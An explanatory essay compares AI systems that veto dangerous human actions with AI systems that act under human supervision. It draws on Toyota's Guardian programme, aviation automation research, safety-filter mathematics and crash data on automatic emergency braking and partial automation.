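# Should AI Block Harmful Human Actions or Act Under Human Supervision?

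## What are the two designs, and where does the comparison come from?

When a person and an AI system share a task in which mistakes are dangerous, the person can act while the AI steps in only to block dangerous actions, or the AI can act while the person supervises. Carmakers have sold both designs for years. Many cars brake by themselves when a collision is imminent, and many can also steer and hold their speed on a highway while the driver watches. People now face the same choice with AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. A programmer can type commands and have an AI block the destructive ones, or can review and approve each command the agent writes.

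In a demonstration Toyota staged on a closed course, a person is driving when another car pulls out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too suddenly for anyone to brake in time. The next lane is clear. The safety system flashes and sounds a warning, moves the person's car into that lane, and brings it back before it reaches an obstruction further on. The person then goes on driving. Gill Pratt, who heads Toyota Research Institute, presented the demonstration at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, and the institute's transcript is titled *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*.

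On the same street, a car that drives itself under supervision has been steering, accelerating and braking for twenty minutes, while the person behind the wheel has only had to watch. The other car pulls out. If the software detects it and swerves, the person does nothing. Otherwise, the person has to notice the danger, realise that the car is not reacting, and take the wheel, all in a second or two.

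In both versions, a crash happens only if the human and the machine both fail. The machine is the backup for the human in the earlier version, while under supervision the human is the backup for a machine that rarely needs one.

### Proposing, acting and stopping

The two designs differ in who proposes an action, who carries it out and who can stop it. A *guardian* is an AI that lets a human propose and carry out actions, and intervenes only to block or correct dangerous ones. A *supervised doer* is an AI that carries out the task itself while a human watches, approves or interrupts. Two other designs could remove the human from the moment-to-moment work. In one, a second AI, called an *AI checker*, reviews what the acting AI does and blocks it where necessary. In the other, the AI acts with no check.

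| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who carries it out | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts, AI vetoes (guardian) | Human | Human | AI, though the human may have an override | Automatic emergency braking |
| AI acts, human supervises (supervised doer) | AI | AI | Human | A car that steers and keeps its speed while the driver watches |
| AI acts, AI checker vetoes | AI | AI | A second AI | A safety system running on top of another firm's self-driving software |
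| AI acts alone | AI | AI | No one has that job | A driverless taxi |

Strictly, a *veto* is the power to stop an action without the power to choose what happens instead. Emergency braking is close to a veto. Toyota's swerve goes well beyond one, because the system briefly chooses the lane. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a version that goes further. When a dashboard camera detects that the driver has fallen asleep, the system takes over, steers the car to a safe halt, and at some point offers control back to an alert driver. Until the driver takes control again, the guardian does all the driving. Because the boundary is blurry, the definition has to rest on the ordinary case, in which a guardian does nothing until something looks wrong.

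### The terms carmakers use

*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) brakes the car when a collision is imminent. *Lane departure prevention* steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane, whereas a lane departure warning only alerts the driver. All three are narrow guardians. *Partial automation* combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. It is a supervised doer because the driver must watch throughout and be ready to take over. Lane centring and lane departure prevention can look alike from the driver's seat because both turn the wheel, but lane departure prevention steers only when the car starts to drift.

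SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into levels, which Toyota's *Automated Driving Whitepaper* (2020) reproduces in a chart. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, including AEB. At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it does both, and the human must supervise constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions without supervision, but the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car never requires the human to take over, though it works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

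Pratt thought Level 3 might be as hard to build as Level 4, even though it sounds like an easy step up from Level 2. He explains why in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES*. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 100 feet every second. To give a driver who is reading or texting 15 seconds of warning, the system would have to spot trouble about 1,500 feet ahead, and do so every time.

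The SAE scale is a poor guide to the choice between guardian and supervised doer. It grades cars by how much of the driving they take over from the human, so a guardian gets no credit on it, however good it becomes. Ryan Eustice, then in charge of automated driving at Toyota's institute, made this point in 2018, according to Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. He did not want the levels changed, since they were about a different goal, relieving the driver of the task.

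### Guardian and Chauffeur

The guardian is named after one of two programmes that Toyota Research Institute ran side by side. Pratt told an audience in 2017 that Guardian would be for drivers who had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and he counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of it. The other programme, Chauffeur, would do the driving itself. According to the institute, both used basically the same perception and planning software, which acted only when needed in Guardian and all the time in Chauffeur.

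By 2019 the institute was putting most of its effort into Guardian, and Pratt described more exactly how it would share the controls. The model was the fighter jet, in which a flight control system translates the pilot's stick movements, thousands of times a second, into commands that keep the aircraft stable and inside a safe envelope. In a car with this "blended envelope control", the driver would feel fully in charge most of the time and feel a nudge near the edge of what is safe. Toyota Research Institute conceded in a press release that the car is the harder case. A car's envelope depends on the vehicle's physics, as a jet's does, but also on where every other vehicle and pedestrian is and what they will do next.

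In Toyota's terms, the comparison is between Guardian and Teammate, not Guardian and Chauffeur. Teammate, a Level 2 system for highways that Toyota planned to sell from 2021, drives under human supervision. Chauffeur meant full self-driving, which Toyota defined in 2020 as driving "without human oversight or fallback responsibility", similar to Levels 4 and 5. (Pratt's usage was inconsistent. The 2017 transcript at one point applies the name to Levels 2 to 5, while the highlights printed above it give Levels 4 and 5.) We can therefore learn little about the safety of supervised cars from evidence about driverless ones.

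Ackerman's interview *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* gives a reason to build a guardian even if the same software might one day drive the car. Pratt called it "just false" that saving lives requires driverless cars. Most miles are easy, and a crash becomes likely when the road becomes harder than the driver can manage at that moment. A machine that covers those moments "doesn't need to be competent at everything all of the time". People still guess what other people will do, which they are good at, and the machine supplies the vigilance.

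Pratt had two further reasons. Replacing much of the American car fleet with Level 4 vehicles would take decades, and people would keep dying in the meantime. The public might also refuse the replacement. Human drivers were killing about 35,000 people a year on American roads. Machines twice as safe would still kill 17,500, and Pratt doubted that society would accept that many deaths from machines. The white paper therefore suggested that Chauffeur might have to be significantly safer than the average driver before society accepted it, while people might require only that Guardian do no harm, on average and as often as possible.

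This safety argument seems broadly right, provided that guardians do prevent crashes, which would have to be checked against crash data. It has limits that Pratt partly granted. A guardian can't help someone who cannot drive, and Pratt told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that there is a purely economic case for removing the driver from taxis and trucks. There is also some tension between the claim that a guardian need only handle the worst cases and Pratt's statement to the same magazine that Guardian was the "technological equivalent to Level 4". The worst cases are the hard ones. For example, before swerving into the next lane, the system must correctly detect that the lane is empty. A guardian's advantage over a driverless car is that it can leave the driving to a person when it is unsure.

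Pratt had a different objection to the supervised doer. He argued that the better the automation, the more people over-trust it. General Motors had responded to this problem by fitting Super Cruise, its Level 2 system, with cameras that track the driver's eyes. Pratt said that in Guardian "we've flipped the whole nature of who guards whom".

### A guardian for machines

Toyota also meant Guardian to monitor self-driving systems. In 2018 Akio Toyoda, then the company's president, announced that Guardian would come as standard on the e-Palette, an electric shuttle for transport services. An operator could install any company's self-driving system and have Guardian run underneath as a redundant check, which Pratt called "belt-and-suspenders". Pratt announced in 2019 that Toyota would offer Guardian to the rest of the industry. Toyota also planned to use it on a fleet of Sienna minivans running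 Uber's self-driving system, with pilot service due in 2021.

In that role Guardian is an AI checker, because it watches a machine. Business writing has since adopted this sense of the word. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines guardian agents as "AI designed to monitor other AI", and Etzioni and Etzioni's *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* had already proposed "AI Guardians" to keep self-driving cars and other learning systems within the law. A "guardian agent" in a product brochure is therefore probably checking a machine's actions rather than a person's. Pratt's argument about human skill doesn't apply to such a checker, because there is no human driver who is good at reading other people.

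### What became of Guardian

Toyota appears never to have sold a product under the Guardian name or publicly cancelled it. The company still says on its Irish website that it is "developing" the system (Toyota, *Automated Driving*). The e-Palette shuttles that carried people at the Tokyo 2020 Games drove themselves at up to 12 miles per hour, but a safety operator aboard monitored them and could take over, so in practice a human did the checking (Toyota UK, *What is the Toyota e-Palette?*). When Toyota put the shuttle on sale in September 2025, it advertised support for Level 2 driving and for other companies' self-driving kits, and did not mention Guardian. It planned to add Level 4 in fiscal 2027 (Toyota, 2025).

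The idea has outlasted the brand, and in a 2026 interview with MOVEMNT, Avinash Balachandran, a vice president at the institute, still argued for aiding drivers rather than replacing them. Toyota's product plans lean toward replacing them. Its Teammate highway system reached the new Lexus IS in 2025 (Toyota, *Lexus world premieres the new IS*). The company intends to sell private cars with what it calls "Level 2++" from 2028 and Level 4 commercial vehicles by 2030 (Loupia, 2026, *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*). In October, Toyota (2026) agreed to build Level 4 taxis around the technology of Waymo, the robotaxi company, with first operations in Japan in 2027. Pratt had expected the guardian to arrive sooner than the chauffeur. Its modest form, AEB, did, but the ambitious version that swerves and accelerates is still a research project, while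 driverless taxis are on the road.

### The older root in aviation

Pratt's question about who guards whom was nearly forty years old by then. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, had worked out the underlying distinction for airliners. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) pointed out that "cockpit automation", which usually meant autopilots, also includes alarms, because an alarm does monitoring that a person would otherwise have to do. The pilot monitors the computer when control of the aircraft is automated, whereas the computer monitors the pilot when the monitoring is automated.

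They drew control and monitoring as two separate axes, each running from manual to automatic, and insisted that a designer could change one without changing the other. A guardian combines manual control with automatic monitoring. A supervised doer does the reverse, as in their example of an automatic landing that the pilots watch with their hands off the controls. Automating both produces an AI with an AI checker. Because the axes are independent, a single vehicle can also combine the designs, as a car with both lane centring and automatic emergency braking does. The remaining question is then whether the human or the AI should act, and a car can have a guardian in either case.

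Wiener and Curry saw problems on both axes. They listed boredom, complacency and the erosion of competence among the hazards of automation, and high workload and fatigue among the hazards of having pilots do everything by hand. Wiener later argued that the old advice to have humans monitor automatic devices "must be reconsidered", and that pilots needed a more active role in control.

A human or machine monitor can make two kinds of error. A *needless intervention* is a block, warning or correction when there was no real danger, and a *miss* is a dangerous action that the monitor lets through. Wiener and Curry describe a case of each. In the first, a Texas International DC-9 was taking off from Denver at about 150 knots when its stall warning went off and the control column began to shake. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before, but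 they had a split second to choose and abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. In the second case, the crew missed the danger. In December 1972, the pilots of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami left the flying to the autopilot while they worked on a faulty landing-gear light. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow spiral down. A chime signaled the loss of altitude, but nobody in the cockpit reacted before the aircraft hit the ground.

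## How does a guardian decide when to step in?

Researchers mostly build guardians to follow the *minimal-intervention rule*, which is to choose, from the actions that keep the system safe, the one closest to what the human is doing. The guardian therefore leaves a safe action alone and changes an unsafe one only as much as safety requires. A program that works this way is called a *safety filter* because the human's commands pass through it on their way to the machine.

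Written as a constrained minimisation, the rule is

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{human}} \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x, u) \in \Omega$$

The state $x$ describes the car and its surroundings at this moment, including the car's speed and the positions of other vehicles. An action $u$ is a combination of steering, throttle and brake, and $U$ contains every combination the car can carry out. The driver's current action is $u_{\text{human}}$. The double bars measure the distance between two actions, and squaring that distance penalizes large corrections especially heavily. The guardian predicts that action $u$ will lead to the state $f(x, u)$, which must lie in the safe set $\Omega$. The car then performs $u^{*}$. If a driver is braking at 20% of full force and the car needs 50% to stay in the safe set, the guardian brakes at 50%, although 100% would also be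 safe.

### The safe set

A state is in the safe set if some way of continuing from it avoids failure indefinitely. This is a stricter test than whether a failure has happened yet. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is already outside the safe set, so a filter would have to step in earlier to prevent the crash.

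The simplest filter lets the human do anything until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler transition. It is a score, $h(x)$, that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the score may fall from one step to the next:

$$h(f(x, u)) \ge \gamma \, h(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

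With $\gamma = 0.7$, a score of 10 may drop to 7 in one step and to 4.9 in the next, but it never reaches zero. The closer the car is to the edge, the less margin it may use up in a step, so corrections start early and are small at first. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this into a minimisation problem that a controller can solve in real time, with cars in mind.

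For most real machines, nobody can compute the exact safe set. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous variables, and modeling a car in traffic takes many more. Engineers can use a smaller set that they can prove safe, but the filter then blocks some harmless actions. They can also train a neural network to estimate the boundary. This works for more complicated systems but doesn't guarantee safety, so the filter may let a dangerous action through.

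A safe set that is too small can make a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that stopped trying to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Learned filters can also be too restrictive. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one, trained on camera images, that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

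### Braking and swerving

Even with a perfect safe set, a guardian must still decide when to step in. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a = 400/16 = 25$ m, so braking alone can prevent the crash only if it starts at least $25/20 = 1.25$ seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. The driver could also steer around the obstacle. Moving 2 m sideways with an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes $\sqrt{2 \times 2/5}$, or about 0.9 seconds, whatever the car's forward speed.

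| | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 25 m | 56 m |
| Last moment to brake | 1.25 s before impact | 1.9 s before impact |
| Last moment to swerve | 0.9 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| Period in which only swerving works | about 0.35 s | about 1 s |
| Impact speed if the brakes come on at the last moment to swerve | 11 m/s | 22 m/s |

A guardian that can only brake, as AEB does, saves a driver who is looking at a phone if it brakes 1.25 seconds before an expected collision. Braking then also interrupts a driver who has seen the obstacle and was about to steer around it a quarter of a second later. Until that moment both drivers hold the wheel straight, so the guardian can't tell them apart by their steering. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would help, though a driver can look at an obstacle and still misjudge it.

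If the guardian waits until 0.9 seconds, it interrupts fewer drivers but can no longer prevent every crash. The car in the example still hits the obstacle, but at 11 m/s instead of 20 m/s, because braking has removed about 70% of its kinetic energy. The compromise is worse at 30 m/s, because the period in which only swerving works is nearly three times as long and late braking removes only about half of the energy.

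A guardian that can steer as well as brake has a larger safe set. It can wait until about 0.9 seconds before impact and then swerve, which is the appeal of the ambitious version that Toyota demonstrated. But that figure is optimistic because it covers only the first 2 m of sideways movement. At that point the car is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s, and it needs another 2 m to straighten out at the same acceleration. The whole swerve takes 4 m of clear road, more than the width of a typical lane. If a cyclist is in that space, the guardian can only brake, and it must start 1.25 seconds before impact.

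Real guardians also have to act slightly before the theoretical last moment, because a computer updates its commands at intervals. At ten updates a second, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m between updates, so it can be safe at one update and unable to avoid a crash by the next. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes every state from which a system could cross the safety boundary within one interval, and has the filter step in there. In a simulated example, a small robot hit an obstacle when its filter used the original boundary and avoided it when the filter used the expanded one. The calculation assumes that whoever is in control does the worst possible thing during the interval. This keeps the filter from stepping in too late, but it also makes the filter intervene earlier on people who would not have done the worst thing.

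### Guardians with people at the controls

*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) applied the minimal-intervention rule to busy streets, with funding from Toyota Research Institute. The system kept the car's controls as close as possible to the driver's while holding the probability of a collision below a chosen threshold. It planned steering and acceleration together, up to nine seconds ahead, and replanned ten times a second. Because it did not forecast what the driver would do next, it gave the driver's current input nearly full weight at first and cut that weight to a tenth within half a second.

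The system also had to allow for what other drivers might do. It drew an ellipse around each vehicle and enlarged it as the forecast became less certain. In one test, the planner let the car merge in front of another vehicle when the researchers left out this uncertainty, but prevented the merge when they included it. A guardian with poorer forecasts will therefore block more manoeuvres that would have been safe.

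Schwarting and colleagues simulated 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, deliberately giving the system unsafe inputs, and it had no collisions. The system changed a calm driver's inputs very little, and it let the driver wait at the intersection for longer than safety required. Fifty runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. The simulation also supplied forecasts of the other vehicles' movements, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* (Naser, 2017) reports extensive tests of the shared controller on a full-scale car, though only on closed tracks.

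These tests did not show how drivers would feel about the corrections. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 83 people raced against one computer-controlled car around the Silverstone circuit, in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and another five without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a smooth filter that followed the minimal-intervention rule with $\gamma = 0.7$. Another 29 had a last-resort filter, which did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set and then overrode the driver completely. The other 25 had no filter. Before that session, the researchers told everyone only that they might receive AI assistance.

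Both filters used the same neural network to judge danger, so the comparison isolates how they intervened. The smooth filter stepped in during 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%. But the smooth filter's corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1.

Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter. Drivers with no filter felt most in control on average, but not significantly more than the smooth-filter group. The smooth-filter group was also more satisfied with its driving than either other group. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive a guardian is, because a driver may barely notice a small correction but resent a sudden takeover.

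The smooth filter reduced the rate of failures (collisions and departures from the track) to nearly zero, significantly below the rate for unassisted drivers. It did not perform significantly better than the last-resort filter, and its effect on collisions alone was not significant. Oh and colleagues did not train the network against an opponent that tries to cause a crash, because a filter that expected one would have made overtaking impossible.

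It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary driving. The participants came from one university, drove a simulator that did not move, and had the filter for only ten minutes. On-screen arrows also showed them each correction as it happened. The assisted drivers may also have come to rely too much on the filters. In the last session, without the filters, both assisted groups' lap times got slower while the unassisted group's kept improving, though these differences were not significant.

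When Oh and colleagues had the smooth filter search every possible action for the closest safe one, as the rule specifies, errors in the neural network led to unsatisfactory safety. They instead restricted the search to 2,000 blends of the driver's action and the filter's best emergency action. Blending in the emergency action compensated for the network's errors in judging danger.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a similar blend on a modified F-16 fighter. Their filter mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The pilot has full control far from any limit, and the backup's share grows as the aircraft approaches one. The filter checks whether a state is safe by simulating the backup manoeuvre from there and confirming that the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout. In 14 test scenarios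 over five flights, the filter enforced every limit the researchers had set on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them.

### What the method needs outside vehicles

A guardian of this kind needs a definition of danger, a prediction of what each action will lead to, and a safe fallback. For aircraft, Singletary and colleagues list these as a safety requirement, a model of the dynamics and a backup manoeuvre. Vehicles are an easier case because engineers agree that a collision is a failure, they have equations of motion, and a car can usually stop. Software, medicine and money are harder in different ways.

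Danger is easiest to define when someone has set a spending limit. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for an AI shopping agent and defines failure as a total above the user's $50 budget. The agent could remove at most five items, so removing cheap ones first could make failure unavoidable before checkout. The filter kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small language model it was built on. GPT-4o, a larger model, also managed seven without a filter, so we can't learn much from this test about how much the filter would help a capable agent.

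Most financial mistakes have no such line, because a bad investment may look like a good one when it is made. In software, the same delete command can be routine or disastrous, depending on whether anyone still needs the files. A doctor may have good reason to prescribe a dose that would be dangerous for most patients. In these cases the guardian has to know something about the person's purpose, whereas a braking system only has to detect that the road is blocked.

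A guardian can make predictions without equations of motion if there are good records. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a filter for software agents from logs of past actions. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. The logs are used to estimate how often each type of action leads from one combination of facts to another. The method widens these estimates to allow for limited data and calculates the highest probability of irreversible harm that any agent could cause within the task. It then forbids actions, starting with those whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of useful work, until that probability falls below a chosen ceiling.

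With this filter in place, seven agents produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. The bound doesn't depend on who chooses the actions, so in principle the filter could also check the actions of a person at a keyboard. For the bound to hold, the engineer must list every possible result of each action and record every fact that matters. Each result must also have the same odds whenever the action is taken in the same recorded situation.

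That last assumption is reasonable for a file system but much weaker for financial markets, where other traders react and the odds change. Patients also differ in ways that a short list of facts will not capture, and the effects of a treatment may take days to appear. For new kinds of harm from advanced AI, there may be no useful logs.

The fallback is the hardest requirement. Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can always halt safely and hand over to a human, unless it has already done harm. They point out that a filter that permits only halting would meet any safety target, and call it "safe and useless". The assumption is fair for many software tasks, since a file that nobody has deleted will still be there tomorrow. But halting halfway through a database migration can leave records split between two systems, and blocking an urgent security patch leaves a server exposed. A delayed purchase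 usually costs little, but a blocked sale in a falling market can cost a lot. In medicine, blocking a prescription leaves the illness untreated.

Pandya and colleagues tested what happens without a good fallback, using a language model that steered a simulated car. One filter could only detect danger and stop. It had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a filter. Adding a separately trained recovery plan barely helped, because the detector checked only one step ahead and detected danger too late for any recovery. The most successful filter had learned detection and recovery together. In the braking example, too, engineers can't set the trigger until they know the fallback, because the last safe moment is 1.25 seconds ahead for a guardian that can only brake and 0.9 seconds for one that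 can swerve.

If every available action leads out of the safe set, the minimisation has no solution. The guardian must then compare harms, such as an untreated infection against a possible drug reaction, although the rule was meant to leave that judgement to the human. The guardian could instead give advice without blocking. Pandya and colleagues also tried this, with a second language model acting as the driver. Advice raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%, although the adviser received the correct manoeuvre from another program and only had to phrase it persuasively. With a driver that responded only to urgent-sounding advice, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Advice prevents less harm than a reliable block would, but where blocking can itself injure the patient, a hospital guardian should usually warn the doctor and leave the order in place.

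## Which of the two designs has reduced crashes?

Automatic emergency braking, the best-studied guardian on the road, has cut the crashes it targets by about half. Nobody has found good evidence that partial automation, the supervised design, prevents more crashes than emergency braking alone. But some guardians have reduced crashes very little, and driverless cars have so far crashed much less often than human drivers.

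### Automatic emergency braking

The largest study is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Nine manufacturers listed the safety equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts at MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these vehicles to police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

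To say "less often", the analysts needed to know how much each group of cars drives. They had no mileage for most of the cars, so they used a substitute, which is how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. A car's own AEB should hardly affect these crashes, and cars that drive more have more of them. If $S$ is the number of crashes in which the car strikes the vehicle ahead, and $C$ the number in which another vehicle strikes it from behind, then

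$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{AEB}}/C_{\text{AEB}}}{S_{\text{none}}/C_{\text{none}}}$$

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checks this method on small SUVs and pickups with known mileage. Those with AEB struck another vehicle in 6,104 crashes and were struck in 25,925, a ratio of 0.235. Those without AEB struck another vehicle in 5,213 crashes and were struck in 10,502, a ratio of 0.496. The raw reduction is 53%, or 48% after adjusting for state, model year and similar factors. Counting crashes per mile instead gave 50%. Vehicles with AEB were hit from behind about 6% less often per mile, so using those crashes as a substitute for mileage may slightly understate the benefit.

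Most of the benefit seems to come from the guardian's power to act. *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS, 2024) summarises an earlier analysis that put the reduction at 16% for cars that only warned of a collision and 49% for cars that also braked. The gap is large, although the two groups of cars may have differed in other ways.

AEB is less effective against the most severe crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55%, but those with a serious or fatal injury by 42%. PARTS suggests high speeds and impaired drivers as possible reasons. The braking arithmetic in the previous section also supports speed as a reason, since late braking removes a smaller share of a faster car's energy.

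| System | Crashes it targets | All severities | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning | Running off the road | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
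| Warning and lane departure prevention | Running off the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | Not significant |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring | Running off the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

Carmakers, which help to run PARTS, have an interest in these results. General Motors also worked with the University of Michigan on a study that found 57% fewer injury crashes with AEB, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). But insurers' researchers also find a benefit, and insurers have no reason to exaggerate it because they pay for crashes.

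The Highway Loss Data Institute, part of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 (IIHS, *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, 2026). Mazdas with AEB alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. This is much less than 49% because the claims cover every kind of accident, including scrapes in parking lots. Claims were 39% lower for cars with the largest bundle of features, which included lane departure prevention, adaptive cruise control, and AEB for pedestrians and for reversing.

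HLDI can't attribute the whole difference to the extra features, because the cars with larger bundles were newer and had better versions of AEB. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further benefit, and HLDI suspects the alert came on too rarely to matter.

### Where emergency braking falls short

Estimates for pedestrians vary more than those for rear-end crashes. PARTS found only 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports that IIHS put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 27% in 2022 and found that the systems work less well at night.

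In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes involving older drivers, curves and wintry roads. PARTS could not establish why, but one possible reason on icy roads is that AEB brakes at the usual moment, which is far too late. If ice cut the braking in the earlier example from 8 m/s² to 2 m/s², the stopping distance would grow from 25 m to 100 m.

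Intersections are a larger gap. *Braking Bad* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, covers two common types of crash there: one car hitting the side of another, and a car turning left in front of oncoming traffic. Together they caused 39.2% of deaths in collisions between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding those in which the striking vehicle first lost traction or left the road. AAA tested four cars, which avoided 17 of 20 rear-end crashes at 30 mph and about 30% at 40 mph. They avoided none of the intersection crashes, Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) reports.

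Rear-end performance has improved since then. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. Performance at intersections has improved less. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four 2026 models AAA tested avoided a crash in standard left-turn tests, but three of them crashed when an oncoming car turned into their path. Four cars is a small sample, but a guardian that passes a standard test can evidently fail in a similar situation.

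### Lane departure prevention

Lane departure prevention has reduced crashes much less than AEB has. Combined with a warning, it reduced road-departure crashes by 5% in the PARTS injury study. The reduction in the mileage study was 13%, but there were so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 25% increase. NHTSA separately estimated a 24% reduction in fatal road-departure crashes, with an interval of 2% to 42%. The system may therefore be more effective against fatal crashes, but nobody has measured this precisely.

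One reason for the weak results is that many drivers switch the system off. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites research showing that only about half leave it on. If half the cars in the PARTS study had it off, a 5% reduction overall would mean about 10% while it was on, which is still far below the reduction from AEB.

Many of these crashes may also be hard to prevent with a small steering correction. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* that a loss of control came before 22% of road-departure crashes and 69% of lane-departure crashes. Once a car is skidding, a small correction will rarely bring it back. Rear-end crashes are easier for AEB to prevent, because in most of them the danger is straight ahead and braking is the right response.

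### What partial automation adds

Cars with partial automation (the supervised doer) also have AEB (the guardian), so researchers can't use them to compare the two designs directly. They can only measure what partial automation adds, by comparing cars that have both with cars that have only AEB.

The PARTS results on lane centring, the continuous-steering half of partial automation, give a rough first answer. Cars with both lane centring and lane departure prevention had 4% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with neither, while cars with prevention but no centring had 5% fewer. For crashes with a moderate or worse injury, the reductions were 11% and 9%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't clearly show that lane centring added any benefit.

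Jessica Cicchino of IIHS made a more careful comparison. She used police records from 17 states to calculate crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Her main analysis covered only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access highways, where drivers use partial automation most.

At first, the results seemed to favour partial automation. Compared with Rogues without front crash prevention, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with AEB, 54% lower for those with AEB and adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with AEB and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. The rate for Rogues with ProPILOT was therefore 26% lower than for Rogues with AEB alone.

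Cicchino then made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less and found a gap at least as large. Drivers seldom use systems like ProPILOT on local roads, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT was preventing the crashes, most of the gap should have disappeared on these roads.

| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had only the guardian | Highways | Roads at or below 35 mph |
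|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |
| BMW, lane-departure crashes | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

*Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

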